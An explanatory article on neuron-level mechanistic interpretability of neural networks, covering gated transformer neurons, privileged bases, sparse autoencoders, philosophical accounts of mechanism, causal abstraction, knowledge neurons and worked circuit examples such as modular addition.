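# Neuron-level mechanistic explanations of neural networks, and how far they can be produced automatically

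## What is a neuron, and what can it do inside a network?

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable constants, called weights. Training runs the calculation on many examples and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. Engineers choose the training procedure and the form of the calculation, but they do not write the method the finished network uses to translate a sentence or add two numbers, and they usually do not know what that method is. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what such systems can do and what anyone understands about how they do it.

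The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to close this gap by studying the parts of a trained network and how they produce its behaviour. Neurons are the obvious parts to start with. A neuron takes in many numbers and puts out one, and a neuron-level explanation accounts for a behaviour by naming the neurons behind it and saying what each contributes. Barez and colleagues trace attempts at such explanations back to the 1980s, before the field had its name. They also describe how researchers in the mid-2010s examined the neurons of recurrent networks (an earlier kind of language model) one by one and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length.

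Networks grew far too large for anyone to read by hand, so researchers now want programs to analyse them. Many neurons also seemed to respond to several unrelated things, so much of the field moved to other units, which a second network has to learn. In November 2026 two groups argued that neurons are more readable than the field had assumed. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) wrote *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* at the company Goodfire, and Shone and Dunlap (2026) wrote *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* in a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic. Readers need to know what a neuron computes to follow that dispute.

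### From text to next-token scores

Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) presents this calculation as a running sum.

Each token in the text starts as a vector, a list of numbers that the model looks up in a table. That vector is the first state of the residual stream at the token's position. The stream then passes through a stack of blocks, each of which reads it, computes something and adds the result back in.

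A block has two halves. The first, attention, moves information between positions. At each position, an attention head computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, multiplies their streams by a matrix, and adds the weighted sum of the results to the current position's stream. In the unfinished sentence "The secretaries near the cars", the last word is "cars", but the verb that follows must agree with "secretaries". Only attention can move the information that "secretaries" is plural from the second word to the last. The second half, the MLP layer, contains the neurons and works on one position at a time.

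After the last block, the model takes the dot product of the stream at the final position with a fixed vector for each token in its vocabulary, multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products. The result is that token's score, or logit. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities.

Since every part only adds to the stream, the final score of "have" is the sum of contributions from the starting vector, each attention head and each MLP layer. This sum is exact once the scale of the final normalisation is fixed (the model rescales the stream to a standard size before each reading, a step the formulas here leave out). But it includes only direct contributions, and what an early layer adds also changes what every later layer computes.

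### Neurons with and without a gate

The simple neuron has two vectors of weights, one for reading and one for writing. It takes the dot product of its input vector v with the stream x, which is a weighted sum of the stream's numbers, and applies a function called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones by zero:

activation = ReLU(v·x)

The neuron then adds activation × w to the residual stream, where w is its output vector. Since w is fixed, only the activation varies between inputs. The MLP layer's output is the sum of these terms, one per neuron, so explaining a simple neuron only requires saying when it fires and what it adds.

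Most current open models use something less tidy. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, proposed MLP layers in which each neuron reads the stream twice and multiplies the results. One variant, SwiGLU, went into the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen families of models, as *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) recounts. A SwiGLU neuron has a gate vector g, an "up" vector u and an output vector w, and

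activation = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)). (Many papers call the same function Swish.) For large positive z, SiLU is nearly z itself. For large negative z it is nearly zero. In between it dips slightly below zero, to about −0.28 at its lowest, and the dip turns out to matter.

Suppose one such neuron acts on a toy stream of two numbers, with g = (0, 1), u = (−0.5, 1) and w = (1, 0). If the stream is (1, 2), the gate input g·x is 2 and the up input u·x is 1.5. SiLU(2) is about 1.76, so the activation is 1.76 × 1.5, or about 2.64, and the stream becomes (3.64, 2). If the stream is instead (2, −1), the gate input is −1 and the up input is −2. SiLU(−1) is about −0.27, so the activation is −0.27 × −2, or about 0.54. The neuron again adds a positive multiple of w because both factors are negative, but what the activation represents may be entirely different.

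| Gate input | Up input | SiLU of gate | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.76 | +2.64 |
| 2 | −1.5 | 1.76 | −2.64 |
| −1 | 2 | −0.27 | −0.54 |
| −1 | −2 | −0.27 | +0.54 |

The bottom two rows are usually weaker, but they can still matter. With a gate input of −1, the neuron would need an up input of nearly −10 to reach the 2.64 of the first row. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, a tool that sorts a neuron's activations by these four cases, examined a neuron in the last layer of the open model OLMo-7B. Its output vector points towards the token "again", and its gate and up vectors both point away from it. When the stream already leans towards "again", both inputs are negative, the activation is positive, and the neuron adds more "again". The strongest activations with both inputs negative occurred where "again" was a likely next token, such as on the word "once". The activations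 with both inputs positive showed no obvious pattern. Researchers have commonly inspected only a neuron's largest positive activations, which here would have turned up the ones with no obvious pattern and missed the interpretable ones.

The sign of an activation doesn't mean much by itself either. Flipping every sign in u and w reverses the sign of all the neuron's activations but doesn't change what the neuron does. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that helps produce the token "John", both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It does so through negative activations, which add −w, while a positive activation would push the other way.

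Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, studied what neurons do using only the weights, by comparing the direction a neuron reads with the direction it writes. Suppose a neuron detects that the residual stream favors "review" as the next token. If its output vector points the same way, the neuron strengthens that prediction, and they call it an enrichment neuron. If the output vector points the opposite way, the neuron weakens the prediction, which they call depletion. If it points in an unrelated direction, the neuron writes something new. The gate can add a condition, such as boosting "review" only where a verb is due. In all twelve models they examined, enrichment neurons dominate the early-middle layers, while later layers tend more towards depletion. They also found many neurons whose gate and up vectors are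 nearly at right angles yet seem to represent the same concept, so the neuron appears to test for it twice. Comparing weights shows what a neuron would do if it fired, but finding out how often it fires, and on what, requires running the model.

The *Neuron Persona Library* covers all 442,368 neurons of Qwen3-8B, an open model of modest size with 36 layers of 12,288 neurons each. It added each neuron's output vector to the residual stream in one run, subtracted it in another, and asked the model "Who are you?" each time. When the vector of neuron 271 in layer 7 was added, the model answered that it was a smallpox virus. In about 4% of the 884,736 replies, the model said it was someone or something other than an AI. These changes to the stream were very large, from half to one and a quarter times its typical length, so they show that a neuron's output vector can change the model's answer,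 but not what the neuron does in normal operation.

### Why neurons and not some other coordinates

A layer's activations form a list of numbers, which can also be described in other coordinates. The usual reason for studying the neurons' own coordinates is that they are a privileged basis, meaning a set of axes that the architecture singles out.

Ferrando and colleagues argue that the neurons' axes are special because the activation function acts on each neuron separately. Without ReLU or SiLU, an MLP layer would be just one matrix followed by another. One could rotate the numbers in the middle by any angle, undo the rotation in the second matrix, and get the same output for every input, so the individual numbers would be arbitrary. ReLU prevents this. For example, if two neurons have inputs (1, −1), ReLU gives (1, 0). Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves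 unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The gated neuron's multiplication has the same effect because it also works neuron by neuron.

This is a reason to look at neurons, but it doesn't guarantee that we will find anything. Bereska and Gavves (2024) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* that meaningful properties can line up with the axes of a privileged basis but need not.

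The residual stream has no privileged basis by design. Every layer reads from it and writes to it through full matrices, so one could rotate the stream and adjust those matrices to match without changing what the model computes. The architecture therefore gives no reason to expect the third number in the stream to be more meaningful than a random direction. The same is true of an MLP layer's output once the neurons' contributions are summed, because that output is in the stream's coordinates. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier work used those output coordinates as the baseline when comparing neurons with learned units, which is not a fair test of neurons.

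In large trained transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream take values up to twenty times larger than the others, which should not happen if the coordinates are arbitrary. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, reproduced the effect in a model with 200 million parameters. Changing the normalisation so that it no longer depended on the choice of coordinates did not remove the effect. When they trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the layers, it learned just as well and the stream's unusual coordinates disappeared, so the model did not need them. By elimination, they provisionally attributed the effect to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales the update to each weight separately and so favours the coordinates in which the weights are stored. A follow-up on LessWrong, *adam optimizer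 causes privileged basis in transformer*, trained a much smaller model with plain gradient descent instead of Adam, and its stream had no privileged basis. The special coordinates look like a by-product of training, so the architectural contrast between neurons and the stream still holds.

### Features, ablation and sparse autoencoders

If the stream's individual coordinates mean nothing, whatever the stream represents must lie along directions in it. Researchers use "feature" to mean a property of the input that the network represents, such as the subject being plural or the text being French. In the simplest picture, each feature corresponds to a direction, and the dot product of the current vector with that direction measures how strongly the feature is present. A single neuron is a special case, a direction along one axis of the activations. Bereska and Gavves observe that if every feature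 lay along a single neuron's axis, understanding a network would be as tractable as characterising its neurons and their connections.

One can test whether a neuron matters for an answer by ablating it, which means replacing its activation with a fixed value. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, and mean ablation sets it to the neuron's average over some body of text. In the sentence about the secretaries, Arora and colleagues would ablate a set of neurons and measure how much the score of "have" minus the score of "has" changes. If a neuron's activation is 2.64 on this input and 2 on average, zero ablation removes 2.64w from the stream, while mean ablation removes only 0.64w. Mean ablation therefore measures only the effect of the neuron's difference from its average, so a neuron that contributes the same amount to every text will appear to have no effect. Zero ablation detects that constant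 contribution, but it risks putting the model into a state that never occurs in normal use, where its behaviour may reveal little about the undisturbed model. Both methods measure how much a neuron matters, but neither shows what it does.

The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is the main rival to reading neurons directly. It answers the worry that a network may hold more features than it has dimensions, on directions that are nearly but not quite at right angles (superposition), in which case no single neuron need correspond to any of them. An SAE is a second, small network that rewrites a vector x from the first as a sum of a few learned directions:

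x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M, with f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

The d's are the learned directions, and the f's are how strongly each is present. Training adjusts W, b, c and the d's to make the sum close to x while keeping most of the f's at zero. M is much larger than the number of entries in x; the SAEs that Arora and colleagues compared with neurons have eight times as many units as the vectors they rewrite have entries. Researchers hope that each d will stand for one thing. The drawbacks are that the SAE has to be trained and that the sum only approximates x, so the SAE doesn't explain whatever the model does with the remainder. Neurons leave no remainder, because they are what the model computes with.

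Anyone can download Qwen3-8B, feed it a thousand tokens and print the correct values of all 442 million neuron activations. They can also change any activation and rerun the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, liken this to a physicist who can see every subatomic particle and move each atom at will. Although the activations contain the whole cause of the model's answer, a person reading them still cannot say why it wrote "have", or whether it would get the verb right in a longer sentence. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the variables that would explain the answer are generally features that researchers must first posit and then discover, rather than neurons.

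## What makes an explanation mechanistic, and when does it reach single neurons?

A list of activations does not explain the "have" in the sentence about the secretaries, just as a list of a cell's molecules does not explain how the cell makes a protein. Philosophers of science have tried to work out what biologists add to such a list when they explain a process, and *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) traces the interpretability field's idea of a mechanism to these philosophers.

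*Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) gives a standard account, which defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a final one. Entities are the parts, and activities are what the parts do. For example, when one nerve cell signals to another, it releases molecules that diffuse across the gap between the cells, bind to receptors on the far side and change the second cell's voltage. This also depends on organisation, because the cells have to be close together and the steps have to happen in order. If a mechanism is written as A → B → C, each arrow has to stand for a known activity, or the explanation has a gap.

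A mechanistic explanation of "have" would identify the parts of the model that register the plural "secretaries", the attention heads that carry this information to the last position, and the neurons there that raise the score of "have" above that of "has". It would also explain how each of them does this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) lists relevance among the norms for such explanations, which need some details of the inner workings but should leave out irrelevant ones. It also notes that scientists use words like "activate" and "cause" as placeholders for processes they have yet to discover. The word "promotes" is such a placeholder in "This neuron promotes 'have'".

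### Deciding which parts belong

Most of a model's neurons presumably have little to do with the verb, so we need a way to identify those that do. In 2007 the philosopher Carl Craver proposed a test called mutual manipulability, under which a part belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour if changing the part changes the behaviour and changing the behaviour changes the part.

In *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, Craver, Glennan and Povich illustrate the test with a roundworm that backs up when someone touches its head. An experimenter can disable a touch-sensitive neuron called ALML and see whether the worm still backs up. She can excite ALML and see whether the worm backs up without a touch. Or she can touch the worm and record whether ALML fires. The same three kinds of experiment work on language models. One can ablate a neuron and see whether "have" becomes less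 likely relative to "has", raise its activation in "The secretary near the cars" and see whether "have" becomes more likely, or swap "secretary" for "secretaries" and see whether the activation changes.

Critics objected that the test is incoherent, although two of them, Baumgartner and Casini (2025), acknowledge that Craver's original account is widely received. A proper intervention on a cause must not also alter the supposed effect directly, but the worm's behaviour consists of what its parts do, so nobody can change the behaviour without changing what the parts do. Craver and colleagues answer by redescribing the experiments. The experimenter touches the worm's head, which starts the process, and watches the movement that ends it, rather than intervening on the backing up itself. A part belongs to the mechanism if it lies causally between the touch and the movement. This answer works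 well for a transformer, because the process starts with a text and ends with a list of scores, and nobody disputes which activations come in between.

Craver and colleagues also require that an intervention make a part do something similar to what it does when the behaviour occurs naturally. For example, driving ALML hard enough to kill it violates this matching condition, because brushing the worm's head makes ALML fire faster but never kills it. The condition is easy to violate with a language model. The Neuron Persona Library's very large changes to the residual stream probably violate it, and so does zero ablation of a neuron whose activation is never near zero in normal use.

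Passing the test is enough to show that a part belongs to the mechanism, but a part that belongs can still fail it. If another neuron takes over when the first is ablated, the model still predicts "have", and the first neuron looks irrelevant even though it is normally responsible for that prediction.

### Other accounts of the same sentence

Many useful accounts of the secretaries sentence are not mechanistic. For example, one can summarise the model's behaviour by measuring how often it gets the verb right as the subject moves further from it. Philosophers call such a summary a phenomenal model because it describes inputs and outputs but not the causal structure between them.

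One can also highlight the most influential input word, using gradients to estimate that "secretaries" raised the score of "have" more than any other word did. Bereska and Gavves note that this requires no understanding of the network's internal structure. That makes the method easier to apply, but the result doesn't explain how the network computed the score.

One can also train a probe, a small classifier that takes the residual stream at "cars" as input and predicts whether the subject is plural. If the probe succeeds, the information is in the stream, but the model may not be using it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) constructs a simple network in which a probe finds information that plays no causal role.

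Knowing the mechanism would allow predictions that the highlighted word and the successful probe don't. For example, if the responsible attention head turned out to look for the first noun in the sentence, one could predict that the model would wrongly continue "Near the cars, the secretary" with "have".

### Neurons and Marr's levels

David Marr argued in 1982 that fully understanding an information-processing system requires three levels of analysis. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) applies these levels to language models. The computational level describes what problem the system solves and why, the algorithmic level describes the procedure, and the implementational level describes the physical material that carries it out, such as brain cells. People still fail to predict what language models can do, even though, as Keller and Eisenmann observe, engineers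 know the chips, the matrix multiplications and the training objective in advance.

Part of the trouble is that the engineers know the objective of predicting the next token, but making a verb agree with a distant subject is a different problem. Although a neuron is software relative to the chip, it belongs to the implementation of the model's procedure for agreement, whatever that is, as a brain cell would. A neuron-level explanation therefore has to state the procedure (find the subject, get its number, choose the verb form) and say which neurons carry out each step. Leaving out the procedure gives only a list of neurons, while leaving out the neurons gives what philosophers call a how-possibly model, a hypothesis about how the network might work.

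### Mattering, responding and computing

People often conflate three kinds of claim about single neurons. Suppose neuron N is in a late layer. "N matters for the choice of 'have'" is a claim about localisation, which one can test by ablating N. "N responds to plural subjects" is a description, which one can test by running many texts through the model. "N reads the subject's number from what a certain attention head wrote, and adds a vector that raises 'have' over 'has'" is a claim about mechanism. The mechanistic claim does not follow from the other two. N might respond to plural subjects without anything using its output, and it might matter only because later layers rely on a constant amount that it adds on every text.

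*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) adopts a similar standard for saying that a part represents something. The part must carry the information, the system must use that information for the task, and it must be possible for the part to be wrong. N would meet the last condition if forcing it to its "singular" value made the model write "has" after "The secretaries near the cars".

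The distinction matters for well-known work on "knowledge neurons". In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for the neurons behind individual facts in BERT, an early transformer that fills in blanks. Their version had 12 blocks with 3,072 neurons each. Given "The capital of Ireland is ___", they raised one neuron's activation from zero to its actual value in twenty steps and used the gradient at each step to estimate how much the probability of "Dublin" was changing. The sum of these estimates is the neuron's attribution score. They selected neurons that scored more than a fifth of the highest score, then kept only those that recurred across most rewordings of the same fact, hoping to exclude neurons that responded to syntax or to particular words.

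This left about four neurons per fact. The low number is less of a discovery than it sounds, because Dai and colleagues adjusted the recurrence threshold until the average fell between two and five. Their later tests are better evidence:

- Setting the neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Neurons chosen only for being highly active had almost no effect.
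- The two neurons for Ireland's capital had an average activation of 5.77 on "Dublin is the capital and largest city of Ireland", but only 1.27 on a sentence that called Dublin an iconic destination.
- Rewriting the neurons' output vectors to favour a different answer made that answer the model's top choice in 34% of cases. The same surgery on random neurons never did.

That is decent evidence for localisation and some evidence for a description. Dai and colleagues went further and hypothesised that the MLP layers store the facts that these neurons express.

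*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu et al., 2024) ran the same search on grammar, using sentences such as "Carl cures those horses", where "that" would be wrong. A single neuron turned up for every pairing of a noun with "these" or "those", and another for most pairings with "this" or "that". The plural neuron seems to track which words tend to occur together rather than the grammatical rule. Suppressing it made plural words such as "both" and "several" less likely and most singular ones more likely, which would fit a neuron for grammatical number. But it also made "scattered" less likely, a word that occurs more often with plurals but can go with a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting". Suppressing these neurons reversed the model's choice between the right and the wrong word in at most 5.2% of cases.

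Niu and colleagues then tested ROME, an editing method that rewrites MLP weights. ROME nearly always changes the targeted answer, but the change doesn't spread to closely related sentences. After an edit made GPT-2 XL name Rome as the capital of Canada, the model still treated Ottawa as the capital when a sentence began with "Ottawa". After another edit, it sent people with a toothache to a lawyer but still sent people with "tooth pain" to a dentist. A third edit made it follow "The authors near the taxi drivers" with "is", but it still used a plural verb after "The pilots near the taxi drivers". Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP layers hold patterns of "token expression" rather than knowledge, and that the rest of the model determines the final output.

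They are right about the word "knowledge", but not all of this evidence counts against the neurons' role in the model's answers. If a model stores the step from Canada to Ottawa separately from the step from Ottawa to Canada, editing one should not change the other, and the neurons behind the first would still be part of how the model gets from Canada to Ottawa. A neuron can also contribute to an answer without determining it. The larger gap is that neither study established a mechanism. Nobody showed what input the four neurons responded to, which earlier parts of the model supplied it, or how the neurons worked together, and Dai and colleagues listed the interactions between knowledge neurons as underexplored.

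### The word "mechanistic"

Whether the knowledge-neuron work counts as "mechanistic interpretability" depends on the definition. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that Saphra and Wiegreffe argued in 2024 that the term has several technical and cultural meanings. The cultural meanings involve two research communities. People first used the term for work on vision models, and according to *Unboxing the Black Box*, a separate community studying language models was at first mostly unaware of that research, though the two had similar goals.

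Technical definitions of mechanistic interpretability vary in strictness. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the term for work on the mechanisms that let networks generalise. Bereska and Gavves want a complete specification of the computation, potentially as explicit as pseudocode. Ayonrinde and Jaburi set four conditions, which *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) spells out. An explanation must be about the network rather than the sampling procedure around it, refer to real entities inside the network, trace a continuous causal chain step by step, and yield testable predictions. The knowledge-neuron work meets every condition except the causal chain, so it is mechanistic in the loose sense of studying a model's internals but does not yet offer a mechanistic explanation in the philosophers' sense.

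### Testing a whole procedure

Causal abstraction is a way to test whether a network really follows a proposed procedure. The 2021 paper by Geiger and colleagues introduces it with a network that adds three digits, x, y and z. If the network first computes S = x + y and then S + z, some group of activations L should hold S.

To find out, we run the network on (1, 2, 3), which gives 6, and on (4, 5, 6). We then rerun it on (1, 2, 3), but replace the activations at L with those from (4, 5, 6). The same swap in the procedure changes S from 1 + 2 to 4 + 5, so the result is 9 + 3 = 12. If L holds x + y and the rest of the network uses it as the procedure does, the network will also output 12. Geiger and colleagues call this swap an interchange intervention.

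A single match proves little. Each digit in the second input is three higher than in the first, so the output would also be 12 if L held y + z or x + z and the rest of the network added the missing digit. Swapping in activations from (4, 0, 9) separates the possibilities:

| What L holds | Output after swap from (4, 5, 6) | Output after swap from (4, 0, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 7 |
| y + z | 12 | 10 |
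| x + z | 12 | 15 |
| x + y, but nothing reads it | 6 | 6 |

A probe would find x + y as easily in the last row as in the first. Attribution would show that L matters in the other rows, but not what L holds, because it gives L only a single number.

For this reason Geiger and colleagues require the outputs to match for every pair of inputs. Real networks rarely meet this requirement, so researchers report the proportion of swaps for which the outputs match, called interchange intervention accuracy. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that the procedure abstracts the network exactly at 100% and approximately below that. The accuracy depends on which swaps researchers test, and *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the theory doesn't specify which to evaluate.

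Verb agreement needs only one intermediate variable, the subject's number. If some activations encode that number, copying them from "The secretary near the cars" into the run on "The secretaries near the cars" should make the model switch from "have" to "has". Copying them from "The secretaries near the car" should change nothing, because only the irrelevant noun differs.

The method has worked on harder tasks. Geiger and colleagues trained two networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another when both contain words such as "every", "some" and "not". A BERT model got 88% right and partly followed a tree-shaped logical procedure that builds up its answer phrase by phrase. An older type of network got 46% right and showed no sign of that procedure.

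### Do concepts line up with neurons?

Causal abstraction does not require L to be a single neuron. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a small hand-built network that determines whether two pairs of items both match or both differ. It compares the first pair with two neurons, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Both are zero exactly when the items are equal, so together they represent whether the items are the same, while either one alone indicates only whether one particular item is larger than the other. When researchers trained a network on this kind of task, they could not match the procedure to any sets of neurons. They found a match only after rotating the activations of a hidden layer, which means describing them in new coordinates that each mix many neurons.

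A representation is localist if each concept has its own unit, and distributed if each concept is spread over many units that also help represent other concepts. Geiger, Harding and Icard credit Paul Smolensky with working out, in 1986, the idea that concepts correspond to linear structures in a network's activity, which need not align with its units. Suppose two neurons have activations a and b, and the network represents "plural" by a + b and "past tense" by a − b. Each neuron then responds to both properties, so neither has a simple description. A later layer takes weighted sums of its inputs, so it can read a + b as easily as a, and there is no obvious reason for training to give "plural" its own neuron.

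Much current work assumes this. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which studies how the Llama model reasons about cyclic concepts, starts from the premise that the individual dimensions of an activation vector will often not be interpretable. Sharkey and colleagues likewise argue that neurons are not the natural units of a network, and compare the early focus on them to the "neuron doctrine" in neuroscience, which treats the single nerve cell as the basic unit of the nervous system.

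The argument for neurons is that the network actually has them, whereas a researcher has to choose a direction. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's condition that explanations refer to real entities seems to favour neurons, although they prefer features. In 1996 the philosopher Stuart Glennan proposed that one should in principle be able to take a part out of a mechanism and study it elsewhere. This also seems to favour neurons, since one can do that with a neuron by copying out its two or three weight vectors. Directions aren't ruled out, because the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a mechanism's components may be distributed and may violate intuitions about where objects begin and end. But Geiger, Harding and Icard concede that rotation makes the supposed parts quite abstract, and that looser translations between network and procedure may justify too many claims about what a network represents,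 a problem of non-uniqueness.

Rotation also weakens the evidence. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, as in much of this work, an optimiser chooses the rotation to make swaps produce the outputs the procedure predicts, so some of the accuracy may come from the search and not the network. Getting equally good matches by swapping a few named neurons, without such fitting, would be stronger evidence that the network follows the procedure.

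## What does a finished neuron-level explanation look like?

Dai and colleagues found neurons that matter for a fact, but didn't show how those neurons work together. A few studies that have gone further suggest that a complete explanation is possible for small things, and that explanations get messier as the network becomes more capable.

### A car from windows, body and wheels

InceptionV1 classifies photographs. It is a convolutional network, meaning it applies each neuron at every position in the image. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied its neurons and connections one at a time, and in a fairly late layer they found a neuron that detects cars.

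The explanation of the car neuron comes from reading its weights. In a convolutional network, the connection between two neurons is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position. A positive weight at the bottom of the grid means that the later neuron fires more when the earlier neuron is active in the lower part of the region the grid covers. The car neuron gets its input from neurons that detect windows, car bodies and wheels. Windows make it fire more when they are at the top of the region, and wheels when they are at the bottom. It therefore fires on windows above wheels, which is how they are arranged on a car.

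This is a small mechanistic explanation in the philosophers' sense. Olah and colleagues hold that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. This explanation implies, for example, that turning the grids upside down should produce a neuron that responds most strongly to overturned cars.

In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah compares an unexplained network to a program whose variables have lost their definitions. Reverse engineering it requires correctly understanding all the neurons, then the weights that connect them. The neurons come first because a reader can't interpret a large weight from a neuron without knowing what that neuron represents.

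The evidence for the car neuron is fairly thin. Olah and colleagues give no figure for how much of its activity the windows, bodies and wheels account for. Their explanation also stops after one layer, because the next layer spreads the car feature over neurons that mostly detect dogs. They argue much more carefully for an earlier family of neurons that detect curves. They generated images that make these neurons fire, checked which photographs do so, drew artificial curves, rotated the images, and read the weights going in and out. In the most demanding test, they set the weights of a new network by hand, using only their understanding of the algorithm. *Curve Circuits* (2021) reports that the hand-made neurons approximate the originals across a range of curve sizes and orientations. But the original curve neurons also have many smaller weights whose role nobody has worked out.

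### Addition on a circle

Addition modulo p works like a clock with p hours, numbered from 0 to p − 1. With p = 5, for example, 2 + 4 = 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer with one block and 512 neurons to add modulo 113. They showed it 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorised these, but took about 10,000 passes through the data to get the other pairs right, a delay known as grokking.

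Nanda and colleagues then worked out the method that the network had learned. It turns each number a into an angle wa, where w = 2πk/p for some whole number k, and represents the angle by its cosine and sine. Adding numbers then means adding angles:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

A matching formula gives the sine. From these two values the network computes a score for every candidate answer c, proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)). The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. Wrong answers can score almost as high at any one frequency k, so the network uses five frequencies and adds the scores. The five waves all peak at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere.

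The evidence is unusually good. A formula with five fitted coefficients explains 95% of the variance in about 1.4 million scores, one for every combination of a, b and c. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple expression in sines and cosines of a single frequency explains over 85% of the variance in activation. Replacing those neurons with their expressions raised the loss (the error that training minimises) by 3% and left accuracy unchanged. Removing the ten directions that carry the five cosines and five sines made the network perform worse than random guessing.

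Knowing the algorithm also let Nanda and colleagues measure its growth during training. The circuit formed gradually between roughly the 1,400th and the 9,400th pass, while accuracy on new pairs was still very poor. Accuracy improved suddenly afterwards, as the network lost what it had memorised. Barez and colleagues think researchers have demonstrated this kind of measurement most completely in grokking.

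### How the neurons do it

There was still a gap. Nanda and colleagues described what goes into the MLP layer and what comes out, but not how the neurons turn one into the other. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, filled it for a closely related network. Theirs uses p = 59, and its attention is fixed so that a and b always get equal weight. Each neuron's input is therefore a contribution from a plus the same function of b. For most neurons that function is nearly a pure wave, so up to scale

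activation = ReLU(cos(wa + f) + cos(wb + f))

Among neurons that share a frequency, the phases f are spread roughly evenly around the circle. Each neuron's effect on the score of answer c is also a wave, cos(wc + 2f), with the same frequency but twice the phase, and the whole layer's computation depends on this doubling.

The usual formula for adding two cosines gives

cos(wa + f) + cos(wb + f) = 2 cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2 + f)

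The factor cos(w(a − b)/2) doesn't contain f, so it is the same for every neuron in the group, and its absolute value can move outside the ReLU. If the factor is negative, every phase shifts by half a turn. But the output wave contains 2f, so the half turn becomes a full turn and doesn't change the output.

Now let θ = w(a + b)/2 + f and D = w(a + b − c). The output wave cos(wc + 2f) is then cos(2θ − D). With many evenly spread phases, summing over neurons approximates an integral over a full turn:

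score of c ∝ 2|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · ∫ ReLU(cos θ) cos(2θ − D) dθ

Expanding gives cos(2θ − D) = cos 2θ cos D + sin 2θ sin D. The sine term integrates to zero, since ReLU(cos θ) is the same at θ and −θ while sin 2θ changes sign. The ReLU removes the half of the circle where cos θ is negative, which leaves cos D times the integral of cos θ cos 2θ from −π/2 to π/2. That integral is 2/3, so

score of c ∝ (4/3) · |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

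This agrees with Yip and colleagues' result, which has 2/3 in place of 4/3 because their network averages the two waves instead of adding them.

A toy version needs only five neurons. Take p = 5 and k = 1, so that w is 72 degrees, and give the neurons phases of 0, 72, 144, 216 and 288 degrees. For a = 2 and b = 4, the neurons contribute the following (rounded) amounts to each answer's score:

| Phase | Activation | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 3 | c = 4 |
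|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 72° | 0.19 | −0.15 | −0.15 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| 144° | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 216° | 0.19 | 0.06 | −0.15 | −0.15 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| 288° | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.10 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The right answer, 1, gets the highest total, and the totals are exactly proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)). Yet two of the three neurons that fire lower the right answer's score. Taken alone, the neuron with phase 72° gives its highest score to 3, and the one with phase 216° gives its highest score to 4. One could describe every neuron correctly and still miss the algorithm, which lies in how the phases relate to each other.

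The factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)| is a weakness because it shrinks the margin for some inputs. It is 0.31 for 2 + 4 but 0.81 for 0 + 1, so the score for 1 would lead by a much smaller margin in the first sum. For larger p the factor can come close to zero, and then all answers nearly tie at that frequency. Using several frequencies helps because a factor that is small at one frequency can be larger at another. With k = 2, the factor for 2 + 4 is 0.81.

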